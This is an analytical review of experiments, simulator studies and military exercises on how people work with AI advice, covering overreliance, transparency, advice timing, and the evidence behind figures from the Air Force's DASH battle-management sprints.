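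It may seem odd that people could make an AI's results worse when they can always accept its advice. But by the team-error formula, the team beats the AI alone only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*h*.

The left side is the share of cases in which people fix the AI's errors, and the right side is the share in which they spoil its correct answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If people correct 40% of those errors and overrule 5% of the 90 correct answers, they fix 4 cases and spoil 4.5, so the AI would have done slightly better without them.

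*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, found the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 before. The new estimate's confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) includes the earlier figure, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become worse.

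The results varied greatly, and more than 92% of the variation in each comparison was due to differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. Which comparisons matter depends on whether the AI could be left to do the task alone. A hospital that can't legally or safely let the AI decide alone will mainly want to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it, and on average people in these experiments did. If the AI could do the task alone, the organisation should also ask whether people are improving the AI's results.

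In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, reported a combination that did beat both humans alone and the AI alone. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's AI model Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly. Individual human raters averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them got 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

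This arrangement avoids much of the problem, because people can't overrule the AI on cases where it is confident and usually right. They also made their judgements without seeing the AI's verdict. The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured it. However, the arrangement also did better than the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

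### What to show people

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it, by showing different groups of raters different parts of its output. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations averaged 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

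Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall the aided raters were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. The same display could still be the more accurate choice for cases where the AI is usually right, but it is risky where the AI is often wrong.

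Studies of other tasks give more support for transparency, which means showing people why a machine recommends something. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested whether people should be able to choose how much information they receive about an automated aid's recommendations. With the aid's help, 73 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 missions. Earlier experiments cited in the paper had found that a more transparent display improved people's use of the automation by 0.43 standard deviations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews which found that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. In its own experiment, transparency improved accuracy, but telling people how confident the automation was did not.

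Jain and colleagues also found that adding a confidence score to the verdict did not significantly improve accuracy, and that raters relied too much on the AI. Reasoning helped in the vehicle tasks but encouraged overreliance in fact-checking, perhaps because a display for choosing a vehicle gives people a few factors to compare for themselves, whereas a written explanation gives the case for one conclusion. Raters who saw quotations had something to check and no argument to follow. This explanation is only a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of display directly in both tasks.

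### When the advice appears

An AI can show its advice immediately, after the person has made a judgement, or only on request. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered logic and estimation questions alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose this order because people who see the advice with the question have less reason to engage with it themselves, which can make overreliance look higher than it is. Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that requiring a decision before the advice appears can reduce overreliance.

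Overreliance in an experiment is realistic, though, if the real system also shows its advice immediately. A dispatcher who sees an alert while the caller is still speaking has not had a chance to form her own view. Testing the alert with people who give their own answer before seeing it would probably make dispatchers look more independent than they will be at work.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. Accuracy scores can hide this effect if they count "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In real work, someone who accepts a wrong answer instead of admitting that she doesn't know will probably not ask a colleague or wait for more information.

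Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In one experiment, it led people to ask for advice much less often. It also made people with access to AI advice more likely to answer correctly. Experiments in which nothing depends on the answer may therefore exaggerate how readily people would defer to an AI at work.

When AI advice is optional, people who ask for it tend to differ in confidence from those who don't. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people wrote plans for up to four events each and could ask an AI for advice. They asked 81% of the time, with 126 people asking every time and 16 never asking. People with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to ask, and their plans were closer to the advice. Asking for advice therefore doesn't mean that someone will treat it critically. A hospital that compares doctors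 who open an optional AI tool with doctors who don't will also be comparing groups with different levels of confidence.

### After people have seen it fail

People who have seen an AI make mistakes may stop using it, even when it would still help them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

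The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, people undervalued the tool most when it had made the fewest errors, and their bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. But they had reason to be cautious, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and ten examples aren't enough to establish an error rate.

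Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because AI systems that fail at easy tasks are harder to predict. But the difference was about one cent and not statistically significant. In this setting at least, people seemed to respond more to how often the tool failed than to which diagrams it failed on. That could lead them to misjudge a tool that is good overall but bad at one kind of task. However, the experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would notice its mistakes.

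Failures can also affect how people treat an AI they work with. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. Players could carry light boxes alone but needed the robot's help with heavy ones. For half the players, the robot failed in the second round. These players trusted and liked the robot less afterwards, and they also became less trustworthy partners to it, on measures of ability, willingness to help and integrity. If something similar happens in a real crew, a robot's failure could continue to hurt the team's performance after the robot is working again, because people will be less willing to do their part of the shared task.

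### Students, frequent failures and short sessions

Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned students to the two kinds of automation, so the 12.1-second delay is very probably due to the automation and not to slower students happening to use it. Their findings about workload, fatigue and trust are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because they measured these states without controlling them.

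The rarity of failures in real work is much harder to reproduce. The automation in that experiment failed on one conflict in five, or about once every 15 minutes. In the flight simulation, the software missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes. At a more realistic failure rate of one in 500, with a conflict every three minutes, each student would have had to work for 25 hours on average to see a single failure and 150 hours to see six.

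It is hard to say how much such frequent and expected failures inflate the catch rate. In the flight simulation, Parasuraman and colleagues found no effect of the failure rate itself, but their most reliable automation still missed one fault in eight. They thought complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable until then.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students, which could bias the results in either direction. An experienced controller may recognise a dangerous pair of aircraft at a glance, which would help her catch a conflict the automation missed. But she may also have years of good experience with the automation and much more to do than a student in an experiment, which could make her less likely to catch it.

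Finally, most participants use the system for a few hours at most. Jain and colleagues found that this can matter when they returned to the same pool of raters for a later round. By then, unaided raters were judging 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations that had helped raters before no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate than raters working alone. In an earlier test, the researchers gave people the quotations and combined their majority verdicts with the AI's, which raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because some of those people had taken part in previous rounds. An organisation that chose its display after the first round would have based the choice on raters less skilled than the ones it would soon have.

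## Simulator studies: trained operators, teams and stress

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online volunteers who had just learned the task, so the results may not hold for professionals. Simulators should be the best place to test whether they do, because researchers can expose professionals to failures without endangering anyone. The simulator studies have been less conclusive than hoped, partly because several never had the AI give bad advice.

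### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The 2014 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that more automation tends to improve routine performance and worsen recovery from failures. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied, in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the studies had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. ("DOA" is degree of automation.)

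The objection matters because a lot can go wrong in a control room even when the automation works perfectly. Suppose a pump breaks and the automation correctly starts the standby pump. The crew has an incident to deal with, but nobody has to take over manually, so more automation should help. The lumberjack effect applies when the automation itself fails, for example by not starting the standby pump, and the crew has to notice.

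Even if Wickens and colleagues are right about the tests, Jamieson and Skraaning still have a point that the laboratory correlation may not apply to control rooms. A control room has alarms, written procedures and several trained people, any of which might catch something that a student at a computer would miss. But a study that could not have revealed a trade-off isn't evidence that there is none, so whether one exists in control rooms seems to be an open question.

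To settle whether more automation improves routine performance but makes crews worse at handling its failures, researchers would need to randomly assign licensed crews to a lower or higher degree of automation in the same simulator. The crews would work without incident long enough to get used to the automation, which would then fail in the same way for both groups. Only the first failure would be a fair test, because crews that had seen one would be looking for another. The researchers would also have to measure routine performance, and to question the crews at random moments before the failure to see whether poor awareness accounted for any difference.

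The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Suppose 80% of crews with less automation would handle the failure properly, compared with 50% of crews with more. Even with a difference this large, researchers would need about 39 crews in each group, or 234 licensed operators at three per crew, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. With ten crews in each group, the expected result would be eight successes against five, which gives a p-value of about 0.35 and could easily be mistaken for no effect. Researchers would need fewer crews if they timed responses instead of counting successes. To show that there is no trade-off, they would also have to state in advance how large a difference would matter, and then rule out a difference of that size.

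### Army aviators and automatic handoffs

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 rated US Army aviators. The aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours, but the task was a simple desktop program, much like the one Parasuraman and colleagues used in 1993. They kept a drifting circle on a target, balanced two fuel tanks, pressed a button whenever a light came on, and retuned a radio when they heard their callsign. Software could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80% on three of them and 85% on the circle, slightly better than a novice.

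The experiment compared two ways of handing a task over to automation. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks then active. When the estimate got too high, the voluntary version turned a switch red to suggest automating a task, and the aviator decided whether to automate it. The forced version automated the task without the aviator's approval, and returned it to the aviator when the estimate fell too low.

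The experiment also compared two displays. The opaque one had only the switches, while the transparent one added a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for acting on it. The panel also gave aviators some influence over how the software made its decisions, so the comparison tested more than the effect of added information. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

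Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload and reduced situational awareness, that voluntary handoff improved awareness and trust, and that the best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoff. They recommend it as the default for Army aviation. However, their own averages contradict part of this. These are the SAGAT scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
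|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was somewhat better with the opaque display, as the paper claims. But projection was much better with the transparent display, the opposite of what the text claims. The combination of transparent and forced, which the paper calls the worst, had the highest scores for both perception and projection.

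The workload results have the same problem. After correction for multiple comparisons, the displays differed reliably on only two of the ten workload measures: how efficiently aviators handled several tasks at once, and how well they responded to the lights. The paper's averages for both are better with the transparent display (0.80 against 0.63 for efficiency, and 67 against 65 for the lights). Aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed, and neither did their heart and pupil measurements, once corrected. One possible explanation is that a sign was reversed when the researchers merged the measures with a statistical method that can produce scores with either sign. The table of averages could also be wrong. Until this is resolved, the study is not a good reason to hide information from pilots.

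The findings on handoff are more solid. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. Aviators also scored much higher on the radio task with voluntary handoff (69 versus 44), perhaps because they could choose a convenient moment to give up a task. However, the type of handoff had no significant overall effect on workload, and perception was slightly but significantly worse with voluntary handoff.

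It isn't clear how far the comprehension scores reflect understanding. One question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to answer for people who flipped the switches themselves. Remembering this is still a benefit, as Bainbridge would have predicted, because people who control a process remember what they did to it. But it doesn't mean that the aviators understood the rest of the situation better.

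Trust is harder still to interpret. Neither the display nor the handoff significantly affected the aviators' answers on a trust questionnaire. The overall effect of handoff came mostly from where they looked. When the software was managing the fuel, for example, they spent about 26% of their viewing time on that task if the handoff had been forced, and 13% if it had been voluntary. Vogl and colleagues count less looking as more trust, and describe that trust as better calibrated. But the software was designed to perform only slightly better than a novice, so looking at it less could equally be complacency. The experiment could not distinguish the two because it did not measure how many of the software's mistakes the aviators caught under each arrangement.

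Voluntary handoff also depends on the pilot noticing a red switch when she has too much to do. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision. That seems right, but no aviator in the experiment faced such an emergency.

### NASA's assistant for drone pilots

NASA researchers tested a smaller group on a more realistic task. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In some trials, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in others the weather worsened around all four drones. The pilots dealt with each event twice, once with an AI assistant and once without. The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a message when the score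 changed, and recommended a response, such as returning to base, once the score reached 50.

The pilots' ratings of workload, situational awareness and trust after each trial did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. Their awareness ratings averaged 27.3 with it and 27.4 without it, on a scale with a maximum of 46. The paper's summary also reports no significant difference in objective performance. However, nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful, and in a later questionnaire the pilots rated the control station significantly higher for the awareness it provided when it included the assistant.

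What the pilots did looks quite different:

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Draining battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Worsening weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the assistant, most of the pilots failed to notice the battery problem. All ten pilots worked both with and without the assistant. Eight acted on the battery only when they had help, and none acted only when they didn't. A standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the battery and 0.06 for the weather. The study was exploratory and the researchers did not set out to test this hypothesis, but citing it as evidence that the assistant made no difference would be a mistake.

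The awareness ratings after each trial may not have shown this difference because pilots who never saw the battery draining did not know they had missed anything. The Army aviators' self-ratings of awareness did not differ significantly between conditions either, although their SAGAT scores differed a great deal. An organisation that relied on self-ratings could reject a useful tool or approve a harmful one.

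Dulchinos and colleagues scripted the assistant's messages in advance and do not describe any wrong recommendations, which is another reason for caution about its apparent success. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendation in both kinds of event, and the tenth acted before it made one. Only half previewed the first action before carrying it out. That worked well here, but the study provides no evidence about what these pilots would do if the assistant told them to land four healthy drones.

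### Teams with AI members

Both experiments tested one person at a time. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, studied teams of three with NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in a fictional city. One player controls hazardous-materials crews, another the police, and another the fire service and ambulances. Many incidents need several of these services. A tanker collision, for instance, requires a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Teams score more for sending the right vehicles quickly.

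The 60 human players were online recruits, not emergency staff. The AI players had learned the game through 200,000 rounds of practice, and they could not use the team's chat. Ten teams of each type played five sessions of five minutes. All-AI teams scored highest, followed by mixed teams and then all-human teams. Mixed teams with one AI member did not score significantly differently from those with two.

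Each player had separate vehicles to send, so the humans never had to check an AI's advice or decide whether to overrule it. The experiment shows that a well-trained program can raise a team's score by doing one of the jobs better than a novice would, but not whether people would notice if the program started sending the wrong trucks.

All-human teams also scored lowest for team situational awareness, while the other three types did not differ significantly from each other. But McNeese and colleagues inferred awareness from whether the right vehicles arrived in the right order and close together in time, and did not ask team members what was going on. A team can score well because one member dispatches quickly, even if the other two have lost track of the incident.

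Players reported much lower perceived team cognition, the sense of shared knowledge and good interaction, when some of their teammates were AIs. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 75 in all-human teams, 44 in teams with one AI and 43 in teams with two. That is a drop of about 42%. The abstract gives the drop as 58%, which is roughly the share of the score that remained. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the questionnaire included questions about whether teammates listen well and express their opinions, and these AIs could do neither.

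Teams whose members felt they understood one another better also tended to score worse. This may only reflect who was on the team, rather than any harm from mutual understanding, because the all-human teams had the most mutual understanding and the lowest scores. Mutual understanding would probably matter more if an AI member failed and the others had to work out what it had left undone, but the experiment did not include such a failure.

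### Misleading cues in poor light

Baker, Hinton and colleagues gave people wrong advice in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025). Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone and had to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI put a red sight on objects it classified as targets and a blue sight on the others. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes. They had 2.5 seconds to respond, and in half the blocks the scene was dark, which made them slower and less accurate.

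In the dark scenes, when the AI was wrong, the average participant was right 43.5% of the time. Because there were two possible answers, this is effectively how often participants caught the AI's errors. Guessing would have given 50%, so the wrong cue must have drawn people away from what they could see. Judging from the overall figures, the AI was wrong on roughly one trial in six.

The researchers then combined the participants' answers to simulate teams that decide by majority vote. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 92% for teams of two to 99% for teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 47% to 43%. Voting works well when people make different mistakes, but here they had all seen the same misleading cue. A colleague who looks at the same alert may therefore be little help in catching what an operator misses. One who has other information, or who hasn't seen the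 alert, is probably much more useful.

Baker and colleagues also recorded brain activity before each response and used it to weight the votes. This raised the accuracy of eight-person teams on the wrong-cue trials to 68%, compared with 54% when they weighted votes by people's stated confidence. Nobody has yet used the method with a live team. The statistics also look stronger than they are, because the paper's 11.7 million simulated decisions all come from the same 17 people, who can be grouped into teams of eight in 24,310 ways.

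A follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), used the dark scenes to compare an AI that answered instantly with a slower, more accurate one. When the fast AI was wrong, participants were right 50% of the time, compared with 61% when the slow one was wrong. Simulated teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast AI's wrong cues and 100% with the slow one's.

Baker and colleagues attribute this to timing. They argue that people comply by reflex with an instant cue, whereas a delay gives them time to form their own impression, which the cue then has to overcome. That fits laboratory evidence that people rely less on advice if they make a judgement before seeing it. However, speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One might expect people to defer more to the more accurate AI, which would make the delay look even more important. But a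 more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so the figures for its errors probably come from fewer trials. The two papers also describe samples of the same size, age and sex, so they may not be independent evidence.

### Whether stress makes people rely on the AI more

The evidence on whether people rely more heavily on a machine under stress differs by the kind of stress, and for some kinds there is very little.

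Surprisingly, sleep loss reduced overreliance on automation in one experiment. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of sleep loss* (2011), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults, once during the day and once at night after a long time awake. When tired, participants checked the aid more carefully and were less prone to complacency and automation bias.

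The tired participants checked advice more carefully, but they did worse on a secondary task and were at greater risk of performing badly when they had to return to manual control. People who know they are tired may concentrate on what seems most important and neglect the rest. This would also help to reconcile the result with that of Griffiths and colleagues, whose students resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt more tired. Checking advice and taking over a task are different skills, and a tired person can become more careful about the first while getting worse at the second. The extra care may not last through a month of night shifts.

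High workload from competing tasks probably increases overreliance, as in the flight-simulation experiments of the 1990s. The students in the air traffic experiment also resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload rose, but some of that may be overload rather than overreliance, since a busy person can miss a failure without having decided to trust the machine.

The drone experiments are weaker evidence about workload than they first appear. The 2025 paper gives the results for wrong cues only in the dark condition, and the 2026 experiment was dark throughout. Without the same results in daylight, we can't tell whether darkness increased reliance on the AI. Greater reliance would be reasonable, because someone who can barely see an object should give more weight to an AI that is right five times out of six, even though she will then make more mistakes when it is wrong.

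None of these experiments varied how long people had to decide (the drone participants always had 2.5 seconds), so they don't show the effect of time pressure. In principle, time pressure could increase or decrease reliance on the AI. An operator with no time to check a recommendation has to accept it or ignore it unchecked, and her choice will depend on her habits and on what happens if she does nothing. If the AI acts unless she objects, its recommendations will be carried out more often when she is rushed, but if it needs her approval, they may be carried out less often.

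This suggests that an organisation should test a tool under each kind of stress separately. People who check carefully in a night-shift test might check very little on a busy afternoon.

### What simulators leave out

Decisions in a simulator have no serious consequences. The NASA pilots lost nothing by sending all four drones back to base. Over a real fire, doing so would leave crews on the ground without an up-to-date map of where the fire was spreading, and the pilots would have to explain their decision. These consequences might make a pilot question the recommendation more carefully. They might also make her follow it more readily, because ignoring a warning that turns out to be correct is hard to defend. Simulator studies don't show which effect is stronger.

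The simulator studies also leave out boredom. The NASA pilots had an emergency in every 15-minute trial, equivalent to 32 in an eight-hour shift. The Army aviators handled four tasks at once and used each version of the software for only ten minutes. In all the recent experiments described here, each person spent an hour or less in test sessions. Real operators may go months without seeing the automation fail, and it would be very hard to recruit licensed crews for a simulator study of that length.

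Finally, a simulator usually includes the crew but not the organisation around it, which decides how many people are on shift, who maintains the system, what the night crew tells the day crew, and whether an operator will get into trouble for overruling the AI. These decisions can change because the tool works. If one pilot copes easily with four drones and an assistant, a manager may reasonably ask her to supervise eight, then twelve. She would have less time to check each recommendation, and the test with four drones would be a poor guide to how well she would check them.

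## Demonstrations and military exercises

Armed forces often test AI teammates in demonstrations and exercises, which produce some of the most impressive figures in the field. These events involve serving personnel and more of the surrounding organisation than most simulator studies. However, the results are usually published in press releases and interviews that give few details of the method.

The US Air Force runs a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, developers work on AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat.

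### 97% against 48%

The third DASH took place in September 2025 at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. Six company teams and one military team worked with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The teams' tools drafted courses of action, which are sequences of actions to achieve a commander's goal, such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

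The 97% is the best machine's score, while the 48% is typical human performance. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human planners. Picking out the top-scoring tool after the event overstates how good it is, even if all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93% through luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap as large as the one reported, so the best tool probably did beat the people on these problems. It would probably score somewhat lower if the Air Force tested it again.

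The test conditions may help explain the human score. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the series, said that the organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. The participants were mostly trained in air operations but had an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. They worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. They often forgot or misremembered details from the roughly 20 pages of documents they had received beforehand.

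The tools received the same documents, but the company with the 97% score had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Its score therefore partly reflects its engineers' preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

The comparison has some value, since wars present staff with unfamiliar problems and a computer's perfect recall is a real advantage. But 48% is a poor estimate of how well experienced staff plan familiar operations. It may also exaggerate how often they would end up without a usable plan. If a crew drafts three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, it has an 86% chance of producing at least one viable plan, though it would still have to recognise which one.

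The published figures also appear to compare machines alone with people alone. In the team-error formula, they correspond to an AI error rate of 3% and an unaided human error rate of 52%. At those rates, the tool would help even if people caught none of its errors, unless they also spoiled about half of its good plans. The catch rate would hardly matter if the figures held in combat, so the important question is whether they would.

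### Who judged the plans

Public accounts of the third DASH leave out much of what a reader would need to judge its results:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who judged whether plans were viable? | The Air Force. The number of judges, and whether they knew which plans came from machines, are not public. |
| How many plans did they judge? | Not public |
| Did the organisers seed failures? | Not public |
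| Did anyone measure situational awareness? | Not public |
| Were developers in the room? | Developers took part and worked with operators. Whether they helped during scored runs is not public. |

An Army experiment tested CADET, a planning aid that expanded a commander's rough concept into a detailed schedule of tasks. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes the evaluation, which was first reported in 2002 and used five scenarios from Army exercises. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans from CADET and from human staffs. The researchers gave both sets of plans the same visual style, which made it harder for the judges to favour one source. The grades were essentially the same, although a plan took about 20 minutes to produce with CADET and about 16 person-hours without it.

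CADET also shows how much planning times can depend on whether they include human review. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, reported that the software took about 20 seconds. A person then reviewed the plan and edited it or changed the original concept, and typically needed 5 to 30 minutes to reach a satisfactory result. The public accounts of the third DASH don't state whether "under one minute" includes any time for a person to read and correct the plan. Ohlund also described the machine recommendations as "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one minute would save about 95% of the time. The two figures may come from different comparisons.

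It is also unclear how good a plan had to be to count as viable. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or a plan may have counted as viable even though it still needed work. In the second case, the comparison should include the time spent finishing the plan.

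### The plans that would not have worked

Officials spoke more openly about errors after the second DASH, held in the summer of 2025, where the tools recommended which weapon to use against each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the machines' accuracy was on par with people's. A few days later, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that leads the series, was more cautious. He told reporters that AI had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

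In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would interfere with the sensor. He blamed the mistake on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. Such a mistake is easy to overlook because the weapon might be a sensible choice on a clear day.

Both accounts can be true, because people make unviable plans too. But a machine as accurate as people can still create far more checking, because it produces so many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The Department of War also mentioned a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would contain 90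 bad ones, and even at 90% it would contain 30. At 20 problems an hour, a crew would have three minutes per problem to find them. In practice the crew would look only at the first few options, so their accuracy matters much more than that of the whole list. The Air Force has not published accuracy figures for those first few options.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, recommended narrow uses of AI in which operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like. This is a sensible way to make checking easier. The third DASH did nearly the opposite by giving people problems outside their expertise. People need the most help with such problems, but they are also least likely to notice when that help is wrong.

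The 97% score doesn't show that the developers had fixed the weather problem, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and the organisers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but a plan can contain serious errors without anything obviously made up. A guessed figure, for example, can look as plausible as a calculated one. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, an Army War College article, describes a generative planning tool called Donovan that guessed movement times instead of calculating them.

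### More tools, but fewer figures

In the first DASH, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario without help, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools (Henley 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Average decision time fell seven-fold. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone had practised before getting the tools, though practice alone seems unlikely to explain a seven-fold change. Having half the crews use the tools first would have balanced out much of this effect.

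The same problem affects the most quoted result from the multi-domain experiment that followed, known as MASH, which the Air Force held in May 2026 and reported in June. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. But the team had also gained a week's experience, and the tool had changed. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that developers sat directly behind the operators and quickly made changes. The operators' job included finding faults in the AI's reasoning. The organisers reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week, but gave no figures.

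MASH linked three tools from different companies, one to identify possible actions against a target, one to match weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and one to build the full plan. Getting the tools to exchange data was an achievement, but it also lets errors pass from one tool to the next. Ohlund had told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If machines did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, about 67% of plans would be free of error. People or later tools might catch some errors, so a useful trial would measure how often they do. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed much faster decisions.

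The next round took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported it in September. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the scenario changed the rules of engagement while the crew was working. The organisers also collected workload data. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing the data on July 22, but the Air Force has not published the results.

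In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports two conclusions from Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Frost said that the data and observations confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain. She also said that the event demonstrated that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. ExecutiveGov, a news site, connects the workload data with the first conclusion. But finding that the work is equally demanding in air and space doesn't show that a tool makes it less demanding. Even proof that workload fell wouldn't show whether operators used the spare attention to check the AI or simply knew less about what was happening.

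In July, developers and operators could see performance measurements after each run. This feedback helps developers improve a tool quickly, but it also encourages them to improve whatever the organisers measure. If the measurements favour speed, a developer may cut a step that would have helped an operator spot a bad recommendation.

### Three minutes in Morocco

African Lion 2026 was a US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Personnel in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Maven, a Palantir system that analyses battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. In one drill, a person approved a target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) that the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

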